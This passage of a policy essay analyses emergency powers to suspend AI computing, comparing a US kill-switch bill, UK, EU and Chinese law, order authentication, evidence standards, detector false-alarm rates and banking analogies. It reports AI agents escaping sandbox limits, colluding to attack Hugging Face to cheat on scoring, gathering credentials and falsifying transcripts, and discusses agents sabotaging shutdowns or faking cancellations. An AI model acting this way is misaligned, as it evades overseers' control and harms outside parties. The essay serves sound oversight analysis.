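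Taking machines offline by court order has a good precedent. In 2011 Microsoft obtained a federal court order against Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Microsoft staff, accompanied by US marshals, then seized servers from five hosting companies in seven American cities. Microsoft knew which buildings to name because it had investigated the network first, but a hospital under attack from unknown servers wouldn't know where they were. A court can also do very little until somebody files a case, so even with a judge on call it is poorly suited to act first in an emergency.

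### Who would hold the proposed powers

H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue the order, acting through CISA's director and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom would have to agree. The Secretary of Homeland Security could act after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". There are four kinds of covered incident: one that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control. Only the first requires deaths or large losses, so the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt, but not on a prediction that a system was about to escape human control.

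Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. The text that Lieu published is narrower: it lets the department update the definitions of companies and technology but leaves the definition of an incident to Congress. This limit is useful because an official who could redefine an emergency could issue orders in almost any situation.

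Another provision gives the Secretary more discretion by requiring companies to be able to suspend any account or user that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or even the service's own terms. An order to use this ability would still require a covered incident and a proportionate response. But officials could use a serious incident to cut off a user they dislike for other reasons. The bill requires a report to Congress on each order but sets no deadline.

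The Department of Homeland Security couldn't switch anything off itself. If a company ignored an order, the department could fine it after notice and a hearing, or refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could sue. If the company still refused, only a judge could force it to comply.

CISA would also need people who could judge an AI incident at short notice, and it would have to hire them before an incident occurred. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has urged Congress to make sure the agency has enough staff, technology and money, and MeriTalk reported that Senate appropriators want more funding and protections for its staff. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US policy at the Institute for Law & AI, called for "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident (LawAI (2026)).

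Britain's proposed clause would let a single minister issue the order. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already gives ministers a broader power to make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. They can use it only if the situation is urgent and existing law is inadequate or too slow, and the regulations lapse within days unless Parliament approves them. The government could in theory use such regulations to stop a data center, but it would have to draft them during the emergency, and operators would have no equipment or rehearsed procedure for complying.

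Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can already request measures that are "necessary and appropriate", including restricting, withdrawing or recalling a general-purpose AI model. If its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a risk across the EU, it may request measures to reduce that risk. A company that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

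The act addresses these requests to "providers", meaning companies that develop models and put them on the market, not cloud companies that only rent out machines. The procedure is also slow. The Commission can begin with a structured dialogue, and it may not learn of an incident for days. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

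China has planned for AI emergencies more openly than most countries. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that sort AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. Under the guidelines, AI services should monitor their systems and act quickly. Zhang and colleagues recommended that regulators also require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit to safeguards in advance. They compared these measures to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

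Neither the guidelines nor the recommendation clearly identifies an official who could order a data center to suspend AI computing. China's Cybersecurity Law allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area with the State Council's approval. Such restrictions could cut a data center off from the network, but they would also affect everyone else in the area.

### State right-to-compute laws

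US states could pass their own suspension laws, but some have moved in the opposite direction. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, protects people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. It requires government restrictions to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. This standard resembles strict scrutiny, the hardest test US courts apply to laws that burden basic rights.

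A Montana official who ordered a colocation operator to switch off three racks running an AI system that was attacking a hospital's computers would have a strong case. The state's interest is compelling, the order is narrow, and breaking into a hospital's computers isn't a lawful purpose. The order would be just as necessary if the developer's own purpose was lawful and the system had departed from it. An order to close the whole building, or one based on a suspicion that later proved wrong, would be harder to defend.

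The act may matter more for duties imposed in advance than for emergency orders. A rule requiring every data center in Montana to install shutdown equipment would burden many operators that will never host a dangerous system, and a court could find it broader than necessary. A rule confined to very large clusters would be easier to defend. The legislature could also write an exception to the act, since one ordinary statute can amend another, but a city or state agency couldn't.

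The act restricts only state and local government in Montana. It can't block a valid federal order, and it doesn't apply to a provider that suspends a customer on its own initiative. If suspension powers varied by state, a developer worried about state shutdown orders could build its largest clusters where those powers are weakest, such as in a state with a law like Montana's.

### Choosing the official

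Giving the decision to one named person is simple and quick, provided that a deputy is always on duty. The danger is that one person could use the power to retaliate against a company, and the June directive raised this concern. It followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of Anthropic's models. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports that Trump had ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, which had filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. This doesn't prove that the directive was also retaliation, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so outsiders had no good way to judge. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted such decisions insulated from "impulse and political favoritism".

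Pressure can also stop an official from acting. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-center company, for suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure, and House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether the Commerce Secretary's family had Nvidia holdings that influenced him. An official whose department also promotes the industry, as Commerce does, may hesitate to halt one of the industry's largest customers.

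Requiring several signatures reduces abuse but makes delay more likely. Suppose each of three officials has a 90% chance of being reachable and approving a justified order within an hour, and a 20% chance of approving an unjustified one under pressure.

| Rule | Justified order approved within an hour | Unjustified order approved |
|---|---|---|
| One named official | 90% | 20% |
| All three officials | 73% | 1% |
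| Any two of the three | 97% | 10% |

With these invented figures, the two-of-three rule beats a single official on both counts. But the calculation assumes that the officials decide independently, and cabinet secretaries who serve the same President don't. If he wants a company shut down, all three may sign. Joint approval works much better when at least one signature must come from someone the President can't dismiss.

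A judge meets that condition. Federal judges can already approve search warrants by telephone, so a court order need not take days, though few judges could assess an AI incident without expert help. In certain emergencies, including an immediate danger of death, federal wiretap law lets specially designated officials begin listening before they have a court order, but they must apply for one within 48 hours. A suspension law could copy this procedure, but a mistaken suspension, unlike a mistaken wiretap, would stop someone's business until the judge ruled.

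An independent agency could offer technical staff and some insulation from political pressure. In the United States, it may be less insulated than its statute suggests. Since *Seila Law v. CFPB* in 2020, the Supreme Court has cut back Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal. The agency would also need staff available at all hours to act quickly in an emergency.

The decision is fastest when a provider is allowed to act while it waits for an official's confirmation. An AI may even make the decision. Axios described OpenAI's planned shutdown system as relying on an AI monitor that watches other models. Letting the provider act first means that its commercial interests, rather than politics, could influence the first few hours. This arrangement also needs a rule for when the official never answers. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, a bill on reviewing models before release,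 would generally let a developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That rule is sensible for bureaucratic delay before a product launch, but it is riskier when a missed deadline means restarting a system that may be attacking people.

| Design | Speed | Protection against abuse | Resistance to political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single official | Minutes, with a deputy always on duty | Weak | Weak |
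| Joint sign-off | Slower, unless any two of several can act | Better | Poor if all the signers answer to one person |
| Court warrant | Hours, once somebody applies | Strong | Strong |
| Independent agency | Minutes with night staff, otherwise a day or more | Fairly strong if it must give reasons | Depends on whether a president can dismiss its head |
| Provider acts, pending confirmation | Fastest | Weak until an official reviews it | Strong at first, but open to commercial bias |

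These designs would probably work better in sequence than alone. Letting the provider suspend computing for a few hours until an official decides is already such a sequence, and a judge could then decide whether the suspension continues. The official should be a duty officer at a technical agency, who could also issue the first order if the provider won't act. A country that already has trusted courts and a capable cyber agency could set this up fairly cheaply. Where the agency is weak or partisan, it would be safer to require a judge's approval before any order that a provider resists, even though this would cause delay.

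### Checking an order at two in the morning

H.R. 9917 has no provision on how a cloud operator should verify that a shutdown order is genuine. For example, a night engineer might get a call from someone who claims to be the duty officer at CISA and says a large developer's account must be offline within ten minutes. The UK clause handles this better because it provides for a secure channel to the minister.

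Criminals already forge urgent official requests. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave some customer data to hackers who posed as police officers and sent fake emergency demands, Bloomberg reported the following year. Some of the demands came from hacked police email accounts, so checking the sender's address was not enough.

A hostile state might use a forged suspension order to shut down a hospital network's computing during an attack, and an extortionist could threaten to send one. A provider that obeyed a forged order might also breach its contract with the customer, since a forgery isn't a binding legal order under terms like those in OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave.

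Genuine orders would also be very rare, which makes each order more suspect. Suppose a provider gets one genuine order in ten years and one convincing forgery every year. Ten of the eleven orders it receives are fake, so without checks it would mostly be obeying impostors. If its checks catch 99% of the forgeries and never reject a genuine order, about 9% of the orders that pass are still fake.

Much of the solution is ordinary security practice. When the law takes effect, the agency and the provider would exchange contact details and cryptographic keys. Each order would carry a digital signature, which the provider's software can check in seconds, and a serial number and expiry time to prevent reuse. The order would also identify the account, the action required and the legal power behind it. The provider's engineer would then call the agency on a number stored in advance, never one supplied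 by the caller, and a second employee would approve the shutdown. CISA already runs a service that gives emergency officials' calls priority when telephone networks are congested, and providers' emergency desks could use a similar service.

All this could take ten minutes if the staff have practiced it. Meanwhile, the provider could limit the damage either way by slowing the workload or cutting its outside connections, if its contract or a safe harbor allows.

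The system that officials want to stop might also interfere with the order. Colgan and colleagues warned that an AI agent might compromise the computers used to carry out a shutdown order. An agent that can imitate an official's voice could also phone in a false cancellation. Instructions to restart a workload therefore need the same checks as instructions to stop it, and the keys and the callback system should be kept on machines that the suspect system can't reach. A paper list of telephone numbers in a locked drawer is a reasonable backup.

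Authentication proves who sent an order but not that the sender was right. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency sent residents an authentic but false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had not prepared one. An agency with the power to suspend computing should have a signed cancellation ready before it sends its first order.

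## How much evidence an emergency suspension needs

Even an authentic order can rest on poor evidence, so a suspension law should specify what an official or provider must show and how sure they must be.

A law could allow an emergency suspension when harm has already happened, when harm is imminent, when an AI system has a dangerous capability, or when someone has broken a rule. Suppose an AI agent is able to break into hospital networks. If capability is enough, officials could suspend the agent as soon as testers discovered this. If the law requires imminent harm, they would need some sign that an attack was coming, and if it requires past harm, they would have to wait until a hospital had been harmed. A law based on broken rules would allow a suspension if the developer had skipped a mandatory shutdown test, even if the agent were harmless.

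Past harm is the easiest ground for suspension to prove, but a suspension that waits for it comes too late to protect the first victims. The earliest warning is a model's capability, but companies use highly capable models every day without incident, so capability alone is a poor reason for an emergency suspension.

The required certainty also varies. Suspicion requires some specific facts that point to an emergency, though an innocent explanation may be more likely. Reasonable grounds require enough evidence to persuade a sensible person, and courts generally refuse to attach a percentage to the phrase. "More likely than not" means a probability above 50%. A demanding standard of proof gives little protection if what must be proved is trivial. For example, an official might be certain that a developer missed a filing deadline but have no reason to think that anyone is in danger.

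### Emergency orders in mines and aviation

US mine-safety law lets a single inspector clear part of a mine. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures to counteract dangerous conditions*, an inspector who finds that "an imminent danger exists" must determine how far it extends and order the operator to withdraw people from that area. The order lasts until an inspector determines that the danger is gone.

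A danger is imminent if one could reasonably expect it to kill or seriously injure someone before the operator can fix it. A judge at the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC) used this test in *Utah Power and Light v. Sol (MSHA)* (1990). A mine inspector doesn't have to find a violation of a safety standard. When FMSHRC reviewed the case in 1991, it noted that the inspector had not charged the company with one.

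The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) needs even less evidence. Under the U.S. Code, the Administrator can issue an order immediately when "of the opinion that an emergency exists" that affects air safety and requires immediate action. Ordinary FAA orders must include findings of fact, but the emergency clause lets the Administrator act "without regard to this part", which seems to waive that requirement. The FAA must then begin a proceeding about the emergency immediately.

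The FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash in five months. Satellite data and wreckage suggested that the crashes might share a cause, but investigators had not established that they did. If the law had required the FAA to show that a common cause was more likely than not, the aircraft might have kept flying longer.

Mine inspectors can also act on rule violations that pose no imminent danger. If an operator has received notice of a pattern of violations and an inspector finds another significant violation within 90 days of the notice, *30 USC 814* requires the inspector to order people out of the affected area.

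| Power | What the official must find | Required certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Mine inspector's imminent-danger order | A danger likely to cause death or serious injury before a fix | A finding, based on what one could reasonably expect |
| FAA emergency order | An air-safety emergency that requires immediate action | The Administrator's opinion |
| Mine inspector's order after a pattern of violations | A further significant violation | A finding |
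| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | A covered incident that "has occurred" | The Secretary's determination |

The imminent-danger test would adapt well to AI. An official could order a suspension if they reasonably expected serious harm before the developer regained control. They would not have to wait for someone to be hurt, and they would have little reason to intervene if the developer was already stopping the system. The main difficulty is that, unlike a mine inspector who can look at a cracked roof, an official judging an AI system would usually depend on records and other people's reports.

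Mine law also has a milder step for conditions that are not yet an imminent danger but could become one, and that existing technology can't fix. Under the U.S. Code, the inspector issues a notice, and further investigation follows before the Secretary of Labor decides what to do.

### What counts as a "covered incident"

Under H.R. 9917, a U.S. House bill, a suspension order would require one of four covered incidents: a sabotaged shutdown, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, concealment, or loss of control. The bill has no test of imminent danger. The deaths or damage must result from conduct that a developer or operator did not intend, and loss of control means that the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

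The damage test would be hard to apply during a fast attack because nobody would yet have a reliable estimate of the losses. The loss-of-control test can be applied much earlier, because loss of control has occurred once a model obtains its own weights without permission while pursuing an unintended goal, even if it has not yet used them.

The words "has occurred" still exclude some imminent harms. If criminals break into a customer's account and prepare to use its model to attack a power grid the next morning, nothing on the list has happened yet, but an official with the mine inspector's power could act that night.

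The bill's definition of loss of control is also very broad. It includes examples, such as disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting or subverting a monitor, but it isn't limited to them and sets no minimum severity. A coding assistant that rewrites a failing test instead of fixing the program has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The Secretary could be certain that this had happened and still have no good reason to shut down the service. The main safeguard is the bill's rule that an order must be proportionate to the incident.

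The sabotage test also doesn't specify who must do the interfering, so an employee who refused to carry out a lawful shutdown instruction could create a covered incident even if the model behaved perfectly. Counting such a refusal might be useful against a stubborn developer, but it has little to do with whether the model is dangerous.

The bill also sets no standard for how sure the Secretary must be. The department would have to consider a graduated framework that requires only evidence of a credible risk. The framework's measures range from throttling to a full shutdown, and the bill ties them to the severity and immediacy of the risk, not to the strength of the evidence.

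### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the agents in these runs were given neither internet access nor a way to contact each other, but they obtained both through a shared service for installing software, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff closed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the service. The people leading that response didn't know the agents had been using the service to communicate.

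OpenAI then resumed a set of difficult hacking tests, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents soon re-established contact. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly. They seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the test would be scored so they could cheat.

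The first obstacle to a suspension under H.R. 9917 would be the bill's exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack grew out of a structured test, but the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's live servers were not part of one. The Secretary could argue that the attack happened outside the test that started it. OpenAI could reply that the bill does not require "other structured testing" to take place in a controlled environment.

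The agents first made unauthorized contact in May, during training, and training is not obviously a test. If a model in training counts as covered technology, loss of control may have occurred weeks before the attack.

Congress could settle the matter by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment. Developers need to provoke bad behavior to study it, and they shouldn't have to fear a shutdown order each time they succeed. That reason for the exclusion no longer applies once the system breaks into another company.

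If the exclusion didn't apply, the Secretary would probably rely on loss of control. OpenAI explained that the models were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026), so the company could argue that their goal was intended and only their methods were not. But OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering credentials and access for the group, which looks much more like an unintended goal.

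It is less clear whether the agents' conduct counts as concealment. They had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, but they were trying to fool the test's scoring system, which may not count as a monitoring mechanism. Their conduct probably does not meet the damage test, since nobody died and OpenAI described the private data they obtained as limited.

The evidence also grew stronger over time, and most of it came late.

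| Date | What people knew | What it might have justified |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | On suspicion, an investigation and a block on the unauthorized connections |
| July 5 | Agents had caused an outage, and security staff had found exposed credentials | On reasonable grounds, a pause in testing until staff understood the cause |
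| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | A search for the machines involved, since nobody had publicly identified them |
| July 20 | OpenAI had connected its own agents to the attack | A full halt, on evidence well above "more likely than not" |

The judgments in the last column were made with hindsight, but OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several warnings. By the time anyone could have proved that OpenAI's agents were responsible, the company was already stopping the test runs.

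A law that required officials to explain an incident before acting would delay them much further. According to The Decoder, METR, the evaluation group that led the outside investigation, accepts that a full inquiry into such an incident could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site and had so much material to review that they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they described the agents as often unreliable.

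### What a provider's records show

A compute provider would usually have less evidence than OpenAI did. Heim and colleagues found that providers already record the hardware a customer uses, how long they use it, the power it draws, and the traffic between machines. The provider can probably tell the type of a large workload and roughly how much computing it has used, but rarely sees its content.

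A runaway agent is a model in use, so in these records it may look like an ordinary chatbot service. Network traffic could reveal more. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to have little contact with the outside world, so a sudden burst of outgoing connections from one would be suspicious. That clue would have been weak in the Hugging Face case, because AI developers routinely download models and data from the company.

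Identifying training is error-prone. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a classifier that uses nine basic readings from each chip, such as temperature and power draw. In tests without attempts at disguise, it recognized 98.9% of training runs but wrongly labeled 3.06% of other workloads as training.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method for detecting AI training from a simulated building's electricity meter. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, which makes the building's power draw rise and fall about once a second. The method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Since each test used five minutes of readings, continuous monitoring of a site that never trained a model would produce about three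 false alarms a day. Other equipment whose power draw has a similar rhythm can also trigger the method.

It is much easier to determine whether a machine is training a model than whether a model has escaped its developer's control. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high for deciding which customers to report to a regulator. A mistaken suspension does far more damage than a mistaken report.

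### Why most alarms would be false

Real emergencies would be so rare that even an excellent detector would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose providers run 100,000 large workloads, one of which is a real emergency. The detector catches 99% of emergencies and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless workloads. It will flag about 100 harmless workloads and, on average, 0.99 real emergencies. The share of alarms that are real is

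0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%

Now suppose that every flagged workload gets a second, independent check, which catches 90% of emergencies and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. The 100 false alarms fall to one, and the 0.99 real alarms fall to about 0.89:

0.89 / (0.89 + 1) ≈ 47%

The second check makes an alarm far more credible, but it also rejects some real emergencies. Together the two checks miss about 11% of emergencies, while the first alone misses 1%.

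| Checks | False alarms remaining | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| First detector only | 100 | 1% |
| Independent second check | 1 | 47% |
| Second check that wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms | 10 | 8% |
| Independent second check, but the first detector raises three times as many false alarms | 3 | 23% |
| Third independent check, as good as the second | 0.01 | 99% |

The third row shows what could happen if the checks were not really independent. For example, both might examine the same network records and mistake the same authorized security scan for an attack. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) raises a similar problem with AI agents that monitor other agents, since they can share the same weaknesses. A victim's report is a better second check because it comes from a different source.

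The fourth row reflects a result in *CURA* (2026), which tested alarms for AI agents that operate computers. When the researchers applied an existing monitor to a frontier model without adjusting it, the monitor's false-alarm rate tripled. A detector that works well on this year's models may therefore need retesting before anyone uses its alarms as grounds for suspending next year's models.

Real detectors can be much worse than the one in this example. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes one that caught 63% of failures by agents doing airline and retail tasks, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. About a quarter of its alarms would be real if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% if 1% failed. If one workload in 100,000 were an emergency, it would raise about 16,000 false alarms for every emergency it caught.

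These figures apply to a provider that scans everything it runs, and they improve greatly when other evidence narrows the search. Suppose a hospital reports an attack and its records show that the traffic came from one of 50 customers. If the original detector then flags one of those 50, the alarm is about 95% likely to be real. A suspension law should therefore give much more weight to an alarm that follows a credible victim report than to one from routine scanning.

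### Matching the measure to the evidence

Under a graduated design, a provider may briefly throttle a workload on weak evidence but may fully halt it only on strong evidence. With the earlier illustrative costs and $200 million of preventable harm, throttling is worthwhile if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds about 5%, and full suspension is worthwhile above 31%. The first alarm in the base-rate example is only 1% likely to be real, so it justifies neither. The provider should investigate, and should suspend the workload if the second check raises the probability to 47%.

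If the preventable harm is $2 billion and mistakes cost the same as before, the thresholds fall to about 0.5% and 4%. The first alarm would then justify throttling while the provider ran the second check. A graduated rule therefore needs to depend on the size of the possible harm as well as the strength of the evidence.

The throttle must also be short. One hundred mistaken throttles add up to about 17 hours of slower computing across all customers if each lasts ten minutes, but more than three months if each lasts a day.

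Research on automated monitors supports reserving drastic measures for strong evidence. In *CURA*, stopping every flagged run cut the share of tasks that the agents fully completed from 80.3% to 72.3%, while passing flagged runs on for further attention avoided that loss. *RESCUE* (2026) examined monitors that stop and reset a robot when it seems to be failing. In one set of tests, the monitor caught 88% of failures, but resetting was worthwhile only if false alarms affected no more than about 1% of successful runs, and they affected 7.25%. The same monitor might have been adequate for a less drastic response, such as asking a person to look.

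Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly concluded that shutting down an AI system has such serious drawbacks that it requires extremely precise detection, but said shutdown may suit some deployments where speed is critical.

A 47% probability also falls just short of "more likely than not", so a law with that standard would forbid the suspension in the $200 million example, even though the expected benefits of suspending clearly exceed the costs. "Reasonable grounds" is a better standard for the first few hours. Requiring a probability above 50% makes sense for continuing the suspension after that, because investigators have had time to gather evidence and the customer's losses are growing.

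| Evidence | Standard | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| One unexplained alarm | Suspicion | Preserve records, contact the customer and run a second check; throttle briefly if the possible harm is very large |
| Two independent signs that serious harm has begun or is imminent | Reasonable grounds | Suspend the workload for a few hours |
| An agency's review finds that the emergency is probably real | More likely than not | Continue the suspension |

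A colocation operator usually can't throttle anything, so the law could help it get a second opinion quickly, for example by having the agency tell it whether other victims have reported the same attack.

OpenAI has adopted a stricter rule for its own systems. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the usual burden of proof, which is reasonable when the company that pauses the work also bears most of the losses. A provider could adapt this by giving a customer 30 minutes to explain an alarm before suspending its workload. But an agent may have falsified the customer's logs, as in the Brown University scenario, so the explanation should prevent a suspension only if it is based on records that the suspect system could not have altered.

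## Lessons from bank reporting immunity, payment holds and asset freezes

For decades, banks have decided on incomplete evidence whether to report a customer, hold a payment or freeze an account. Each step has its own rules on proof, protection and delay, and some have been in use long enough to judge how well they work.

| Mechanism | What prompts it | What happens to the money | What the customer learns |
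|---|---|---|---|
| US suspicious activity report | Suspicion of a possible crime | Nothing, unless the bank or a court takes a separate step | Nothing, because the law forbids telling them |
| UK consent request | Suspicion that property comes from crime | The bank waits up to seven working days, and longer after a refusal | Usually very little |
| UK payment delay, since 2024 | Reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster has tricked the customer | The bank waits up to four business days | That there is a delay, and why |
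| Sanctions freeze | The customer's name is on a government list | The bank holds it until the government licenses its release or removes the name | That the bank has frozen it; the list is public |

### A safe harbor for reports

US banks must report certain suspected crimes to the government, normally within 30 days of detecting them, but filing a report doesn't oblige them to stop the transaction. Under the statute (OpenJurist, *31 U.S.C. § 5318*), a bank "shall not be liable to any person" for making the report or for failing to tell the customer about it. This immunity covers claims under federal law, state law and contracts, but it doesn't stop the government from suing or prosecuting the bank.

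Bank reporting immunity covers only the disclosure. If a bank reports a customer and then chooses to freeze the account, the statute gives it no express protection against a claim over the freeze. The law firm Riker Danzig described a ruling that protected a bank even though it had not filed the official form. The court also recognized that some claims might be too remote from the reporting to be covered.

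Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a bank must act in good faith to receive immunity for disclosing customer information. In *Lopez v. First Union National Bank of Florida* (1997), Patricia Lopez alleged that her bank had twice shown federal agents the details of wire transfers to her based only on their "verbal instructions". A judge later issued a seizure warrant, and the bank surrendered her balance of about $271,000. The government kept $108,359 and returned the rest. The Eleventh Circuit held that immunity required either a good-faith suspicion or some legal authority, such as the warrant, and that an official's unexplained request was not enough.

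In a companion case, BankAtlantic noticed unusual movements of money and allegedly gave agents access to the records of about 1,100 accounts. The agents seized the accounts and later released 400 to 600 of them after finding no connection to money laundering. The court said the bank needed a good-faith basis for linking each account to the suspicious activity.

That rule would suit compute providers. A provider that traced an attack to one account would have immunity for suspending a second account that used the same stolen credentials, but not for suspending every AI customer in the data center.

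The Second Circuit's *Lee v. Bankers Trust Company* (1999) rejected the good-faith requirement. Let Lee, a former managing director of the bank, claimed that it had defamed him in a report. The court noted that the statute doesn't mention good faith and that Congress had dropped such a condition from an earlier draft. The requirement would also force banks to prove their good faith in court even though the law forbade them to reveal that they had filed a report.

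The First Circuit took the same side in *Stoutt v. Banco Popular de Puerto Rico* (2003). Palmer Stoutt had overdrawn his account by $300,000 while apparently being scammed. His bank reported suspected fraud, the FBI arrested him, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. The court found the policy arguments evenly balanced. Without a good-faith condition, some victims of malicious reports would have no remedy. Adding the condition would make honest banks face trial more often, because judges can seldom decide from documents alone what somebody believed. The court took some comfort in knowing that officials filter reports before acting on them and can punish deliberate lies.

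The same court again described the protection as absolute in *AER Advisors Inc. v. Fidelity Brokerage Services, LLC* (2019), according to Money Laundering Watch's *First Circuit Confirms Broad Civil Immunity for Filing a SAR* (2019). Most courts agree, according to *Federal Court Reaffirms Protections for Financial Institutions*, an advisory from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports. But a Louisiana appeals court followed *Lopez* in 2009, and the US Supreme Court declined to review that case, according to Gunster's *SAR Filers Beware*.

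The case for unqualified immunity is weaker for a compute provider that suspends a customer, because the suspension causes harm before any official has screened the evidence. The secrecy argument from *Lee* also mostly doesn't apply, since a developer whose machines have stopped knows about it, and the provider can usually explain itself in court. The First Circuit's concern about trials still applies, because a provider with a 95% chance of proving its good faith might spend years in litigation doing so.

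A legislature could therefore give providers unconditional immunity for reporting an alarm to an agency and conditional immunity for acting on it. It should also copy the reference to contracts, because breach of contract is the claim providers have most reason to fear.

Investigators sometimes want a bank to keep a suspect's account open so that they can watch it. Under a 2021 provision in govinfo's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, a bank that agrees to such a request in writing isn't liable under the reporting laws for keeping the account open. Every request must have an end date, and FinCEN must receive a copy within two business days. A compute agency might need something similar, for example to let a rogue agent run for another hour while investigators trace its copies. The banking provision protects the bank from regulators but not from claims by people the customer harms in the meantime,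 and an AI attack could harm many people.

### Waiting for consent in Britain

Under British law, a bank that transfers money it suspects to be the proceeds of crime may commit an offence. It can protect itself by holding the payment, reporting its suspicion to the National Crime Agency (NCA) and asking for consent to proceed, usually called a "defence against money laundering".

Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, the agency has seven working days to refuse consent. If it doesn't answer, the law treats the bank as having consent. A refusal starts a 31-day moratorium, during which investigators can seek a court order over the money. If the moratorium ends without one, the bank can make the payment without committing the offence.

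The *Criminal Finances Act 2017* gave courts the power to extend the moratorium by up to 31 days at a time, to a maximum of 186 extra days, if investigators are working diligently and need longer. Suppose a bank asked for consent on Monday, June 1, 2026. If it heard nothing, it could pay on June 11. If the agency refused on June 10, the moratorium would last until July 10, and extensions could take it to January 12, 2027.

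These periods are far too long for most computing. A developer that rents 25,000 chips at an illustrative $2 an hour each pays $1.2 million a day, so a hold from June 1 through July 10 would leave $48 million of computing unused. A bank customer whose account was frozen for the same period would keep the full balance and lose only the chance to spend or invest it during the freeze.

The customer can do little during the hold. Bank staff who reveal the report commit the crime of "tipping off" if doing so is likely to harm an investigation. *Money laundering*, an article on a Court of Appeal ruling, reports that when a bank has frozen an account on suspicion, judges should not intervene during the notice and moratorium periods. But the same court held in a 2007 case that the agency needs a good reason to refuse consent and must give consent once that reason no longer exists (summarized in *Proceeds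 of Crime*, New Law Journal, 2007).

In 2006 and 2007, HSBC's private bank held several payments for a customer, Jayesh Shah, while it waited for consent, and these short delays allegedly did him great damage. One of the held payments was a small sum for a former employee, who told the authorities in Zimbabwe that Shah was under suspicion. The authorities froze and seized his investments there, and Shah claimed more than $300 million from HSBC.

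In 2010 the Court of Appeal ruled that HSBC might have to prove at trial that its staff had been suspicious. The High Court ruled for the bank in 2012. It accepted that the staff had been suspicious and found an implied term in the contract that allowed the bank to delay a suspicious payment. Suspicion is a low standard in this area of law, requiring only a possibility that is "more than fanciful".

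Parliament has since made banks immune from civil claims over disclosures they make in good faith. *Shah* is still useful for drafting a compute law, because HSBC had to litigate for about five years to establish that it could lawfully wait. A statute could expressly allow operators to wait, so that judges would not have to imply that term into each contract. Judges would also find it much harder to imply the term into a contract like OpenAI's with CoreWeave, which expressly restricts suspension.

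### How the consent system performs

British businesses filed 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) states that only 57,666 of them included a request for consent. Banks made nearly half of these requests, but solicitors, casinos and universities also used the system.

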